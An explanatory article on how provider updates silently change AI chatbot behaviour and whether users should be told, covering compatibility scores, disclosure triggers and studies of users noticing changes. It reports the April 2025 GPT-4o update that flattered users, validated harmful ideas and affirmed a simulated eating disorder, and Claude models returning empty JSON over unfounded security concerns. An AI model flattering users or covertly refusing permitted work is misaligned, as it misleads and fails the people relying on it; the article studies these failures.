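# Telling users that an updated AI model now behaves differently

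## What an update changes and why users might need to know

AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. They run on the provider's computers, so the provider can change them at any time without users installing anything. These changes are frequent and range from replacing the underlying AI model to editing one line of its instructions. The product usually keeps the same name.

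People who use a chatbot regularly learn when they can trust its answers and when they should check them. An update can make some of that knowledge outdated. The natural remedy is to tell users that the system has changed, and providers already publish many such messages. Whether these messages lead people to rely on the new version more sensibly depends on the software and, at least as much, on how people respond to them.

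### What sits behind a chatbot's name

Several components contribute to every answer. The central one is the model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training and used to compute a likely continuation of the text so far. The provider places a system prompt before the user's words, with standing instructions on tone, length and conduct that users normally do not see. Safety filters, smaller AI systems also known as classifiers, check requests for dangerous content. If the provider runs more than one model, a router sends each request to one of them.

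*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of what AI providers disclose after release, sorts changes into three layers by where they occur. The model layer covers changes to the weights. The system layer covers changes to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing time per answer. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

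At the model layer, the provider can replace the whole model. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and the requests that Apple's Siri passes to ChatGPT also moved to the new model, according to 9to5Mac. The provider can also retrain a model without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new training.

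A system prompt can matter as much. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. In one of a wider set of tests, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, two models each scored 3% lower with the line in place, and Anthropic removed it after four days. Developers who used the same models through the API saw no change.

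Filters and routing decide which model answers. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, because the company feared someone might use the stronger one to build a biological weapon. Anthropic retrained the filter in August but kept the same product name. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filter switched models about 85% less often in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users see a notice when a switch happens and a label naming the model that answered. OpenAI's router also sends some conversations to a different model. An October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* says that conversations showing signs of acute distress would now go to GPT-5 Instant, even when the user had picked a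 different non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Developers call a fixed version of a model a snapshot, and a stable name that the provider can point at a different snapshot at any time an alias. DeepSeek has offered developers the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. In autumn 2026 OpenAI told developers that the snapshot behind one of its API entries "will be regularly updated". Two of the nine providers in the survey publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which snapshot is behind it.

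A model's behaviour can change a lot under the same API alias. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to a simulated user who is sliding into delusion or conspiracy theory. They compared their own results from October 2025 with an August run that used the same fourteen opening prompts and aliases. In August, the GPT-5 alias produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as feeding the delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the proportions were roughly reversed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which component changed. But the GPT-4o alias scored about the same on both dates, so a quirk of the test probably doesn't explain the difference.

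Users of a model with the same name can see different behaviour on the same day. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering on the Free and Go plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans, according to the copy of the notice in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Two colleagues on different plans could therefore have described GPT-6 differently that week and both been right.

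Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not publicly disclose it. An undisclosed change to a filter counts, even if the model's weights don't change.

### Capability, reliability, refusals and manner

For the person typing, the layer matters less than the effect, and effects come in four kinds.

Capability is what the system can do at all. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the cutoff for GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024. The model could then answer questions about a film that opened in spring 2024 without searching the web, which it would have needed to do before.

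Reliability is how often the model is right on a given kind of task. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spends on a question, and mistakenly shortened it for the "Extended" setting too, which it restored on 4 February. For more than three weeks, a person who had picked Extended to check a mortgage calculation got less computation under the same setting name. OpenAI gave no figure for the effect on accuracy, but Anthropic has written that longer thinking generally improves its own models' output. An update that makes a model more reliable on average may still make it fail on cases its predecessor got right. Researchers measure this with a compatibility score.

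Refusals are requests that a system declines or passes to a weaker system. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's biology filter in the model's first week but got a normal reply soon afterwards.

An update can change a system's manner, or how it talks. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…", so a person asking for a soup recipe would more often get the recipe without a hook at the end.

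These kinds of change overlap. A filter that sends a question to a weaker model changes both which model answers and how reliable the answer is. A model whose manner becomes more agreeable will be wrong more often when the user is wrong.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard terms for describing how users respond to an update predate chatbots. *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on autopilots, factory controls and similar machinery, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is behaviour, such as engaging the autopilot or accepting a chatbot's answer without checking it. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A user in a hurry may accept an answer she half doubts, and another may ignore a system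 he trusts because opening it is too much trouble. A study that finds a change in reported trust therefore doesn't by itself show a change in reliance.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which leads people to misuse the system. They call trust that falls short distrust (more recently, under-trust), which leads people not to use a system that would help them. An update can make trust miscalibrated without any change in the user, because it can change what the system can do. Suppose a model answers 95 of every 100 questions about employment law correctly, and the owner of a small firm has reasonably learned to act on its answers. If an update lowers that figure to 80 and the owner trusts the model as much as before, that trust is now overtrust, and the firm acts on 20 wrong answers in every 100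 instead of 5.

The harm from trusting an updated model too little is less visible. A nurse who tried Fable 5 in June 2026 would have found that it passed nearly every clinical question to a weaker model. If she took her questions elsewhere and never came back, she missed the August change, after which Fable 5 answered most of them itself.

Lee and See also describe functional specificity, the degree to which trust distinguishes between a system's parts and functions, and temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows changes over time. Users need both after an update. If a new version is better at writing code but worse at summarising contracts, their trust should rise for code and fall for contracts, so trusting it "a bit more" overall would be a mistake for contracts. Users therefore have to recalibrate task by task, adjusting their trust and reliance to the new reliability.

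Lee and See describe performance, meaning a system's current and past operation, as one basis of trust in it. After an update, the record of past operation is of a different system.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented public case of an update going wrong began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The rollout finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two posts in which OpenAI explained what happened.

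The cause was the model's training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree regardless of merit. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the added signal taught the model to agree more.

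OpenAI had tested the new version before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the required pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

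OpenAI told users very little, and anyone who read its announcements would have expected a slightly better ChatGPT. Its release note of 25 April mentioned better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality" (Neowin, 2025).

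Over the weekend, users found that the model praised them extravagantly. OpenAI later said the effects also included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger. OpenAI wrote that user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The release notes for 29 April give "overly agreeable responses" as the reason for the reversal.

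OpenAI's second post, on 2 May, covered communication as well as training. The company wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had not contained enough information. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to include known limitations with incremental updates, as it already did with major launches. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release.

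A fuller note in April could have disclosed the new reward signal and the testers' doubts, but it could not have warned of flattery on the scale that followed, because OpenAI had not measured any. The company had acknowledged the broader difficulty in August 2024, when it told users about an earlier GPT-4o update and said that working out how to measure and communicate changes in behaviour was still a research problem.

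OpenAI has since kept its promise about limitations inconsistently. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it listed known faults, including stray sounds resembling advertisements or background music. But its release notes for the GPT-5.2 Instant update of February 2026 and the two GPT-5.3 Instant updates of March list only improvements. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

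### The argument for telling users

OpenAI's promise rests on the argument that a provider should tell users when an updated model behaves differently, because telling them will help them rely on the model appropriately. Most people find this argument obvious, and providers, regulators and researchers tend to leave it unstated. Its conclusion depends on all five of its premises.

1. People rely on a model according to what they have learned about it, whether from their own use, from other people or from the provider.
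2. An update can make that learning false, so that a habit which suited the old version no longer suits the new one.
3. People do not reliably discover this unaided.
4. A notice reaches the people whom the change affects, they understand it, and it moves their reliance the right way: down on tasks where the model has become worse, and up where it has become better.
5. The gain exceeds the cost, and the cost includes the attention that the notice takes from other messages.

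## Which changes matter to a user

A change matters to a user if it invalidates their rule, often unstated, for when to rely on the model. For example, a lawyer might accept a chatbot's summaries of short letters but look up every court case it cites. After an update, she may keep accepting summaries she should now check, or keep looking up citations she could now accept.

On this definition, the same update can matter to one user and not to another, so an overall accuracy figure can't show whether it matters to a particular user. Finding out requires comparing the old and new versions case by case and having some idea of which cases people trust the model on.

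### Compatible updates

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, applied the idea to people's habits. In their setting, an AI system recommends an action and a person decides whether to follow it. They write h₁ for the old version, h₂ for the new one and x for a case. A(x, h₁(x)) means that the old version's recommendation is right for that case, and m(x) means that the user trusts the AI on it. An update is locally compatible with the user's rule m if:

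for every x, m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)).

In words, wherever the user trusts the AI and the old version was right, the new version is right too. A provider with millions of users can't track each person's rule, so Bansal and colleagues also define a globally compatible update, which leaves the user out:

for every x, A(x, h₁(x)) implies A(x, h₂(x)).

An update like this has no new errors at all, so it is locally compatible with any rule a user might follow. That is hard to achieve in practice. The compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

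C(h₁, h₂) = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right.

The score ranges from 0, when the new version fails on everything the old one got right, to 1, when it makes no new errors.

These definitions cover only misplaced trust. A globally compatible update can still leave people checking answers they no longer need to check, so users may have something to learn even when an update gets a perfect score.

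Bansal and colleagues studied how new errors affect people by hiring online workers to play a game. The workers judged whether boxes on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI teammate called Marvin. They could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. The researchers assigned the true answers at random, so workers could not get better at judging boxes and could only learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

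Each game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 one of three kinds of update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The first kept Marvin's errors on the same type of box. The second, a compatible update, narrowed the type, say from blue squares to small blue squares, and added no new errors. The third, an incompatible update, introduced errors on boxes that Marvin had previously got right. The compatible update raised the workers' earnings. After the incompatible one, workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

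That relearning was unusually easy in the game because three words could describe the pattern and every round ended with feedback. But someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may not find out for a year whether the answer was right.

Bansal and colleagues then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained one model on 200 examples and a replacement on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a hospital patient would die and whether a borrower would default. The replacement performed better overall on every task, with both training methods they tried. Its compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The 0.40 came from one of the hospital models, where the replacement was wrong on 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Few product updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores don't predict what a chatbot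 update will do. But they do show that an update can make a model much better overall and still introduce many new errors.

The reason is that standard training penalises wrong answers without regard to what the old version did. Bansal and colleagues added a term to the penalty:

L_c = L + λ_c · D

Here L is the usual penalty, D is the same penalty counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ_c sets the weight of D. Raising λ_c reduced new errors, at first with little loss of overall performance and later with more. A provider can therefore prevent some of the changes it would otherwise have to explain.

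### New errors in language models

Several studies from 2026 looked for new errors in updates to language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested five updates to small models that anyone can download. It gives each update a compatibility score, which is the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct. The best score was 0.97, for an update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 on school maths problems. The worst was 0.45, for an update to the Mistral model on harder maths, even though the model's accuracy on that test rose by 1.8 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, all five updates scored between 0.71 and 0.75.

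Some of those losses are probably luck. A model that is unsure of an answer may get it right once and wrong the next time without any update. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore asked each model the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by only 1.6 points, but the model became reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Asking each question only once would have missed 42% of these changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise.

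Cacioli also broke the results down by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Qwen 3 improved in physics and got worse in law, though its total number of losses was no higher than chance could produce. Changes by subject matter because people form rules about what a model is good at by subject. They don't remember which of 2,000 questions it gets wrong, but a student can learn that it is good at physics, and a student who had learned that about Llama 3 would have a less reliable rule after the update.

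Commercial models show the same mixture of gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
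|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

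Every row contains both gains and losses, as do Xu and Wu's three direct comparisons of GPT-5.4 and Sol. Xu and Wu deliberately picked tests on which these models sometimes fail, so the shares are likely to be lower in everyday use, where the models get most things right.

How much the change in the last row matters also depends on the user. Xu and Wu scored the instruction test twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance for surface formatting. Sol lost 3.9 points under strict scoring but only 0.04 under tolerant scoring. Someone reading Sol's answers would hardly have noticed a decline, but a company whose software expects answers in an exact format would have seen more failures.

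The wording of a request can reverse the effect of an update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares human and language-model grades of how well search results match a query. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another.

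### What telling is worth: a worked example

An invented example with the payoffs from Bansal and colleagues' game shows how an update can matter and how much a notice could help. Out of 100 cases, the old version is right on 80, the new one is right on 85, and both are right on 72. The new version therefore makes 8 new errors and corrects 13 old ones. The compatibility score is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90.

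The user gains 4 cents by accepting a right answer and loses 16 by accepting a wrong one, so accepting pays only if the model is right more than 80% of the time. She has learned that the old version was always right on one recognisable group of 40 cases, so she accepts those answers and earns 160 cents. The old version was right on only 40 of the other 60 cases, so she checks all 60, which earns her nothing but is still her best option.

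Now suppose that all 8 new errors fall in the group she trusts. If she keeps the same habit, she accepts 32 correct answers, worth 128 cents, and 8 wrong ones, which cost 128 cents, so she earns nothing. On the other 60 cases the new version is right 53 times, so a fully informed user would accept those answers and earn 212 − 112 = 100 cents. Telling her everything is therefore worth 100 cents, but she is still 60 cents worse off than before the update, although the model is more accurate. No notice can recover those 60 cents; the provider would have to avoid the new errors or let her keep the old version.

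In this example, the new version is right on exactly 80% of the trusted group, which is the break-even point, so a warning about that group alone would gain her nothing. All 100 cents come from learning that the other 60 cases are now good enough to accept. The warning would be worth more if mistakes cost more. If a wrong acceptance cost 20 cents, she would lose 32 cents by keeping her old habit after the update, and the warning would prevent that loss.

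Whether telling her about the update helps depends on where the new errors fall. If all 8 were among the 60 cases she already checks, the new version would still be right on 85 cases and the compatibility score would still be 0.90. It would remain perfect on her trusted group and be right on 45 of the other 60, or 75%, which is too low for her to accept its answers there without checking. Her current rule would still be the best one, so telling her about the update would not help her.

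| | Old version | New errors in the trusted group | New errors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the trusted group of 40 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Right in the other 60 | 40 | 53 | 45 |
| Earnings from the old habit | 160 cents | 0 cents | 160 cents |
| Earnings of a fully informed user | 160 cents | 100 cents | 160 cents |
| Value of telling | – | 100 cents | 0 cents |

This user needs to know which kinds of case the updated model handles worse and which it handles better. She can't learn this from a provider's published accuracy and overall compatibility score.

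### Hard cases

A warmer tone is often harmless. If a model starts greeting people more kindly but gives the same recipes, nobody's rule for when to trust its recipes fails. But some people use tone as evidence. A user might check an answer whenever the model sounds hesitant, and that rule stops working if an update makes the model sound equally sure of everything, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was worse because the model also agreed with users more, so people could no longer rely on it as they had to object to a bad plan. People can also miss a tone that never affected which answers they accepted. That loss is real, but it falls outside this definition because it doesn't involve reliance.

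Users usually notice a new refusal at once, with some annoyance, because the model replies "I can't help with that." A refusal that doesn't look like one is more serious. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test of Claude models on programming tasks. Given a prompt with missing data, the older Haiku 3.5 produced the requested JSON, a common format for passing data between programs. Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. A program that received it could easily have treated it as a genuine result with nothing in it. Lifted refusals are also hard to discover, because the people who would benefit have stopped asking, like the nurse who gave up on Fable 5 before its biology filter improved.

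An improvement that a user doesn't act on is a missed opportunity only if the model has become reliable enough to accept. In the example's middle column, the new version became good enough to accept on 60 cases that the user was still checking, so her rule was too cautious and a notice could have fixed it. In the last column, the model also improved on those 60 cases, from 40 right to 45, but remained too unreliable to accept. A release note might feature this even though the improvement gives her no reason to do anything differently.

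The hardest case is a change that harms 1% of users. It matters as much to them as if it harmed everyone, and in April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's users was about five million people a week. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face and uses an AI system that detects cancerous moles with 70% accuracy. An update raises its overall accuracy to 90%, but its accuracy on faces is now only 60%. The doctor may notice and stop trusting the system altogether, or may not notice and trust it on faces, where it has become worse.

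Real examples can be just as narrow. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that in its experiments Claude Haiku 3 preserved every doctest, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them again. Doctests are short examples in a Python program's documentation that also serve as tests. Most Claude users have never written one, but a team whose quality checks depended on doctests would have lost those checks.

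Averages hide such groups from providers too. Xu and Wu cite a July 2026 post by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux about usage quotas. Sottiaux wrote that the team had focused on average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and had missed cases where usage was much higher.

When a change harms 1% of users, the provider should notify only those users if it can find them, because a message to everyone would be irrelevant to the other 99%. Providers can also partly reduce the harm through training. Martinez and colleagues gave extra weight to a particular user's past cases when updating a model, which improved the balance between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average. The improvement exceeded 300% for one student in their data, while a few others did slightly worse.

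### Three triggers for disclosure

No provider knows the rules that millions of people follow, so a workable policy must depend on something the provider can observe. Abraham and Bucknall proposed such a policy in August 2026. They object that current AI governance frameworks require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without clearly defining either word. They suggest replacing those words with three triggers, each with its own duty.

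A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark results shift beyond a threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety questions change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider would then have to repeat the full safety evaluation.

Under a drift trigger, a provider would have to update its documentation when a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change too much. One sign would be that the model follows a required output format less often while keeping the same name.

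A component trigger applies when the provider changes the system layer around the model, such as the system prompt or a filter. The provider would have to record the change in a disclosure log within a fixed period.

Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative. They don't specify which behaviours should count or how much drift is too much, and those choices would largely determine what the policy does in practice.

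The proposal's component trigger would have covered Anthropic's 100-word limit for Claude Code. A duty that depended on measured harm would not have applied when the company added the limit, because Anthropic's tests had found no harm. The component trigger covers only what surrounds the model, so it would not have covered the retraining that was the main cause of the change in GPT-4o's behavior in April 2025. Disclosure of that update would have depended on the other two triggers, and therefore on whether anyone's tests included prompts that tempt a model to flatter, which OpenAI's required tests did not.

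The triggers also don't measure whether a user's rule has become wrong. In the worked example, a benchmark would show a rise from 80 to 85 whether the new errors fell inside or outside the group the user trusted. A drift measure would show that answers had changed, but not whether the changes were in areas where people relied on them. Compatibility scores for separate kinds of task would come closer, since people who trust the model with contracts could at least see a low score for contracts and take care. The proposed duties serve regulators, auditors and researchers first. Users can read the log, but nobody notifies them of new entries.

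### Reasons to leave some changes unannounced

Providers edit prompts, filters and routing all the time, so a user who received a message about every edit would have to read many irrelevant ones to find the one that concerned her. A log of every change largely avoids this problem, because people can ignore it until they need it. A company or researcher who notices something odd can then look up what changed that day.

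Unnecessary notices can also harm users directly. The user in the last column of the table has a rule that still works perfectly after the update. If she reads a true notice that "some answers may be less accurate" and starts checking everything, her earnings fall from 160 cents to nothing. A provider that can't say which tasks a change affects should hesitate before sending a general warning, though it can still record the change.

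It is often difficult to say which tasks a change affects. Bansal and colleagues point out that an update can shift a model's errors in arbitrary ways, and that developers often can't summarise the shift in terms people understand. Sheng and Lu tried to use signals such as the model's confidence to predict which correct answers an update would break, but found none that worked across all tasks and updates. Cacioli's results are more encouraging because they include a description anyone can use, "worse at physics". A provider has to test by subject or task to find out whether a change can be summarised like that.

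Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed thresholds because these would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits and remove some of the flexibility that silent updates allow. Abraham and Bucknall reply that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already work under formal rules for disclosing changes. They use the comparison to show that such rules can coexist with fast-moving technology, not to claim that AI carries the same risks. They also concede that a provider could tune its model to pass the reference tests while its behaviour drifted in areas the tests don't cover. Changing the tests regularly, or letting outsiders run private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

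Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold the causes of a change than its effects. A detailed account of a new training method or routing system could help a competitor, but it wouldn't help a user decide whether to check a contract summary. She needs to know that summaries of long contracts have become less reliable. Providers can also disclose a good deal about causes when they want to. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI described the reward signal it had added to GPT-4o's training.

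A more serious worry is that announcements about filters will help people evade them. A note that a filter has become more lenient on some topic suggests where to try. Here too, how much a note helps them depends on its detail. A nurse could learn from Anthropic's report on its retrained biology filter that Fable 5 was worth another try, but the report would have given little help to someone looking for wording that would get past the filter. People who want to evade a filter are also likely to probe it repeatedly and discover changes for themselves, while ordinary users have no reason to. The worry is most justified when a filter has stopped working by accident, because an immediate announcement would point to the gap. In that case the provider can repair the filter first and publish the entry afterwards.

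## Whether users notice a change they were not told about

The argument for telling users that a model has changed depends on users not reliably noticing by themselves, since a notice would otherwise add little. Researchers can test whether people notice by changing a model without saying so and asking them whether it has changed.

### A hidden switch between two models

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, ran this test with portraits from the American Civil War. They hired 252 people online and gave each of them eight search tasks. In each task, a person saw one portrait and a ranked list of similar faces from a database, and decided which, if any, showed the same individual. One of two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, produced the list. The software chose the model at random for each task and did not show which one it had used. From the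 second task on, people also said whether the model seemed the same as in the previous task, which gave 1,764 judgements.

The older model returned 378 faces per search on average, most of them wrong, and the newer one returned 20. People could see the counts for both tasks on the screen where they made the comparison.

Participants were right 48.87% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When the model had changed, they said "different" in 57.0% of cases. When it had not, they still said "different" in 61.6% and correctly said "same" in only 38.4%. Mohanty and colleagues take this to mean that people were better at noticing a change than at noticing its absence, but participants simply leaned towards answering "different". The three percentages imply that the model had changed in about 56% of the comparisons, so answering "different" every time would have been more accurate than the participants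 were.

Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception, separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a leaning towards one answer. It uses the hit rate H, here how often people said "different" after a real change, and the false-alarm rate F, how often they said it when there was no change. Sensitivity is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With H = 0.570 and F = 0.616:

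d′ = 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12

For comparison, 69% hits and 31% false alarms would give a d′ of 1. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell a change from no change. People have no reason to be consistently wrong, so the small negative value is best read as zero.

The portrait usually changed from one task to the next, so the results would have looked different even if the model had stayed the same. One participant saw the same two matches again and concluded it was the "same AI", although the model had changed. Another thought a new model was paying attention to ethnic features, when the model was the same as before. People's answers were related to how accurate the model had seemed in each task. The number of results had no detectable effect on their answers, and neither did the waiting time, which the researchers increased by 12 seconds in some searches.

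| | 2017 model | 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| True matches the model retrieved, in the researchers' own test | 54% | 76% |
| Users' rating of its accuracy (−100 to 100) | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| Users' recall: matches they found, of those in the results | 56.1% | 62.6% |
| Users' precision: share of their chosen matches that were right | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Users' false positive rate when the results held no true match | 25.4% | 27.5% |

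The newer model was much better, but it raised users' recall only from 56% to 63% and left their precision flat. The recall figure understates the benefit because it counts only matches that the model had already retrieved. Multiplying the model's recall by the users' suggests that the chance of finding a given match rose from roughly 30% to 48%. Most of that gain came from the model retrieving more matches, since users judged the faces it showed them only slightly better than before.

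People couldn't tell when the model had changed, but they still responded to its quality. Without knowing which model they were using, they rated the newer one as more accurate, spent about 17 seconds less on each task with it, and scrolled past fewer faces. Believing that the model had switched changed almost nothing, except that people scrolled through two more results. People can therefore adjust somewhat to an update without noticing it, at least when they can inspect the results themselves. Here they could compare two faces by eye, which is easier than checking a chatbot's summary of a contract they haven't read.

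Eight short tasks also gave people little time to get to know either model, and they could be switched back and forth between the two. Most real updates come after people have used one version for weeks or months, so a regular user has a better chance of noticing a change.

### Ten regular users compare the models

Mohanty and colleagues also studied regular users. In April 2023, Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website for identifying such portraits, added the 2021 model next to the 2017 one, with a button to switch between them. Ten active users each investigated ten photographs and kept diaries for two weeks as they did so. The site labelled one model as new but did not explain how it differed.

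Seven of the ten users generally preferred the new model. Across the 100 photographs, users chose the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. Much of the disagreement was about the length of the list. One user gave up looking after the first 50 faces, while another liked the idea that the right one might be far down the page. The second user also considered the old model "quite a bit more accurate", which contradicted the researchers' measurements.

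The users also developed what the researchers call folk theories, which are informal explanations of how a system works. One thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another thought the old one focused more on facial features. Two suspected that the old model took soldiers' caps into account. One came to believe that the new model read words tagged on the photographs. Some felt that the old model was slower, although both took the same time to return results.

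These were experienced users who knew which model was new and could run both on the same photograph. They saw differences but disagreed about what they were. Someone who decides that the new model is good with hats, for example, will rely on it more for portraits with hats, whether or not they are right.

### Noticing changed explanations

When an AI system gives reasons, users can also spot a change in those. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people use a model's advice to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. With each recommendation, the model highlighted the two features that had most influenced it, such as a borrower's income and credit score. The researchers announced an update after 15 cases, then gave people 15 more. Within each experiment, everyone got the same recommendations after the update, but some people saw the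 model highlight the same kinds of features as before and others saw mostly different ones. Because people knew about the update, they only had to notice how it had affected the explanations.

Many people in Wang and Yin's experiments did not notice the change. To see that a new version is different, a person has to know how the old one behaved, and more than 70% of participants had not learned this from the 15 cases chosen to teach it. Before the update, Wang and Yin asked three questions about patterns repeated in those cases. Only 98 of 361 people in the mushroom experiment answered all three correctly, as did 112 of 394 and 120 of 412 in two loan experiments. In both loan experiments, people who answered all three correctly reported larger changes when the explanations had changed more, while the others showed no reliable sign of noticing.

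The changed explanations had no detectable effect on how often people followed the advice, but they affected reported trust. In one loan experiment, the old model highlighted features that most people consider irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, and the update replaced them with features such as credit score. Reported trust rose. In the other, the update made the opposite change and reported trust fell. The effects were clearest among people who had understood the old model. Since every group within an experiment received the same recommendations, the differences in trust came from how sensible the reasons looked.

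### The same questions every day

A chatbot user rarely asks the same question twice, so she can't easily tell whether an unusual answer comes from a changed model or from a different question. Researchers avoid this problem by sending a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. They also repeat each prompt within a short time to see how much the answers vary without any update. If answers on later dates differ by clearly more than that, something has probably changed, and researchers can tell when if the answers shift suddenly.

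*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) summarizes some earlier research on how models' answers change over time. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed that the June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved substantially differently from the March versions. Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models nearly every day during the 2024 US election campaign and found that answers sometimes drifted slowly and sometimes changed suddenly. Some of the sudden changes coincided with known updates, but others had no explanation.

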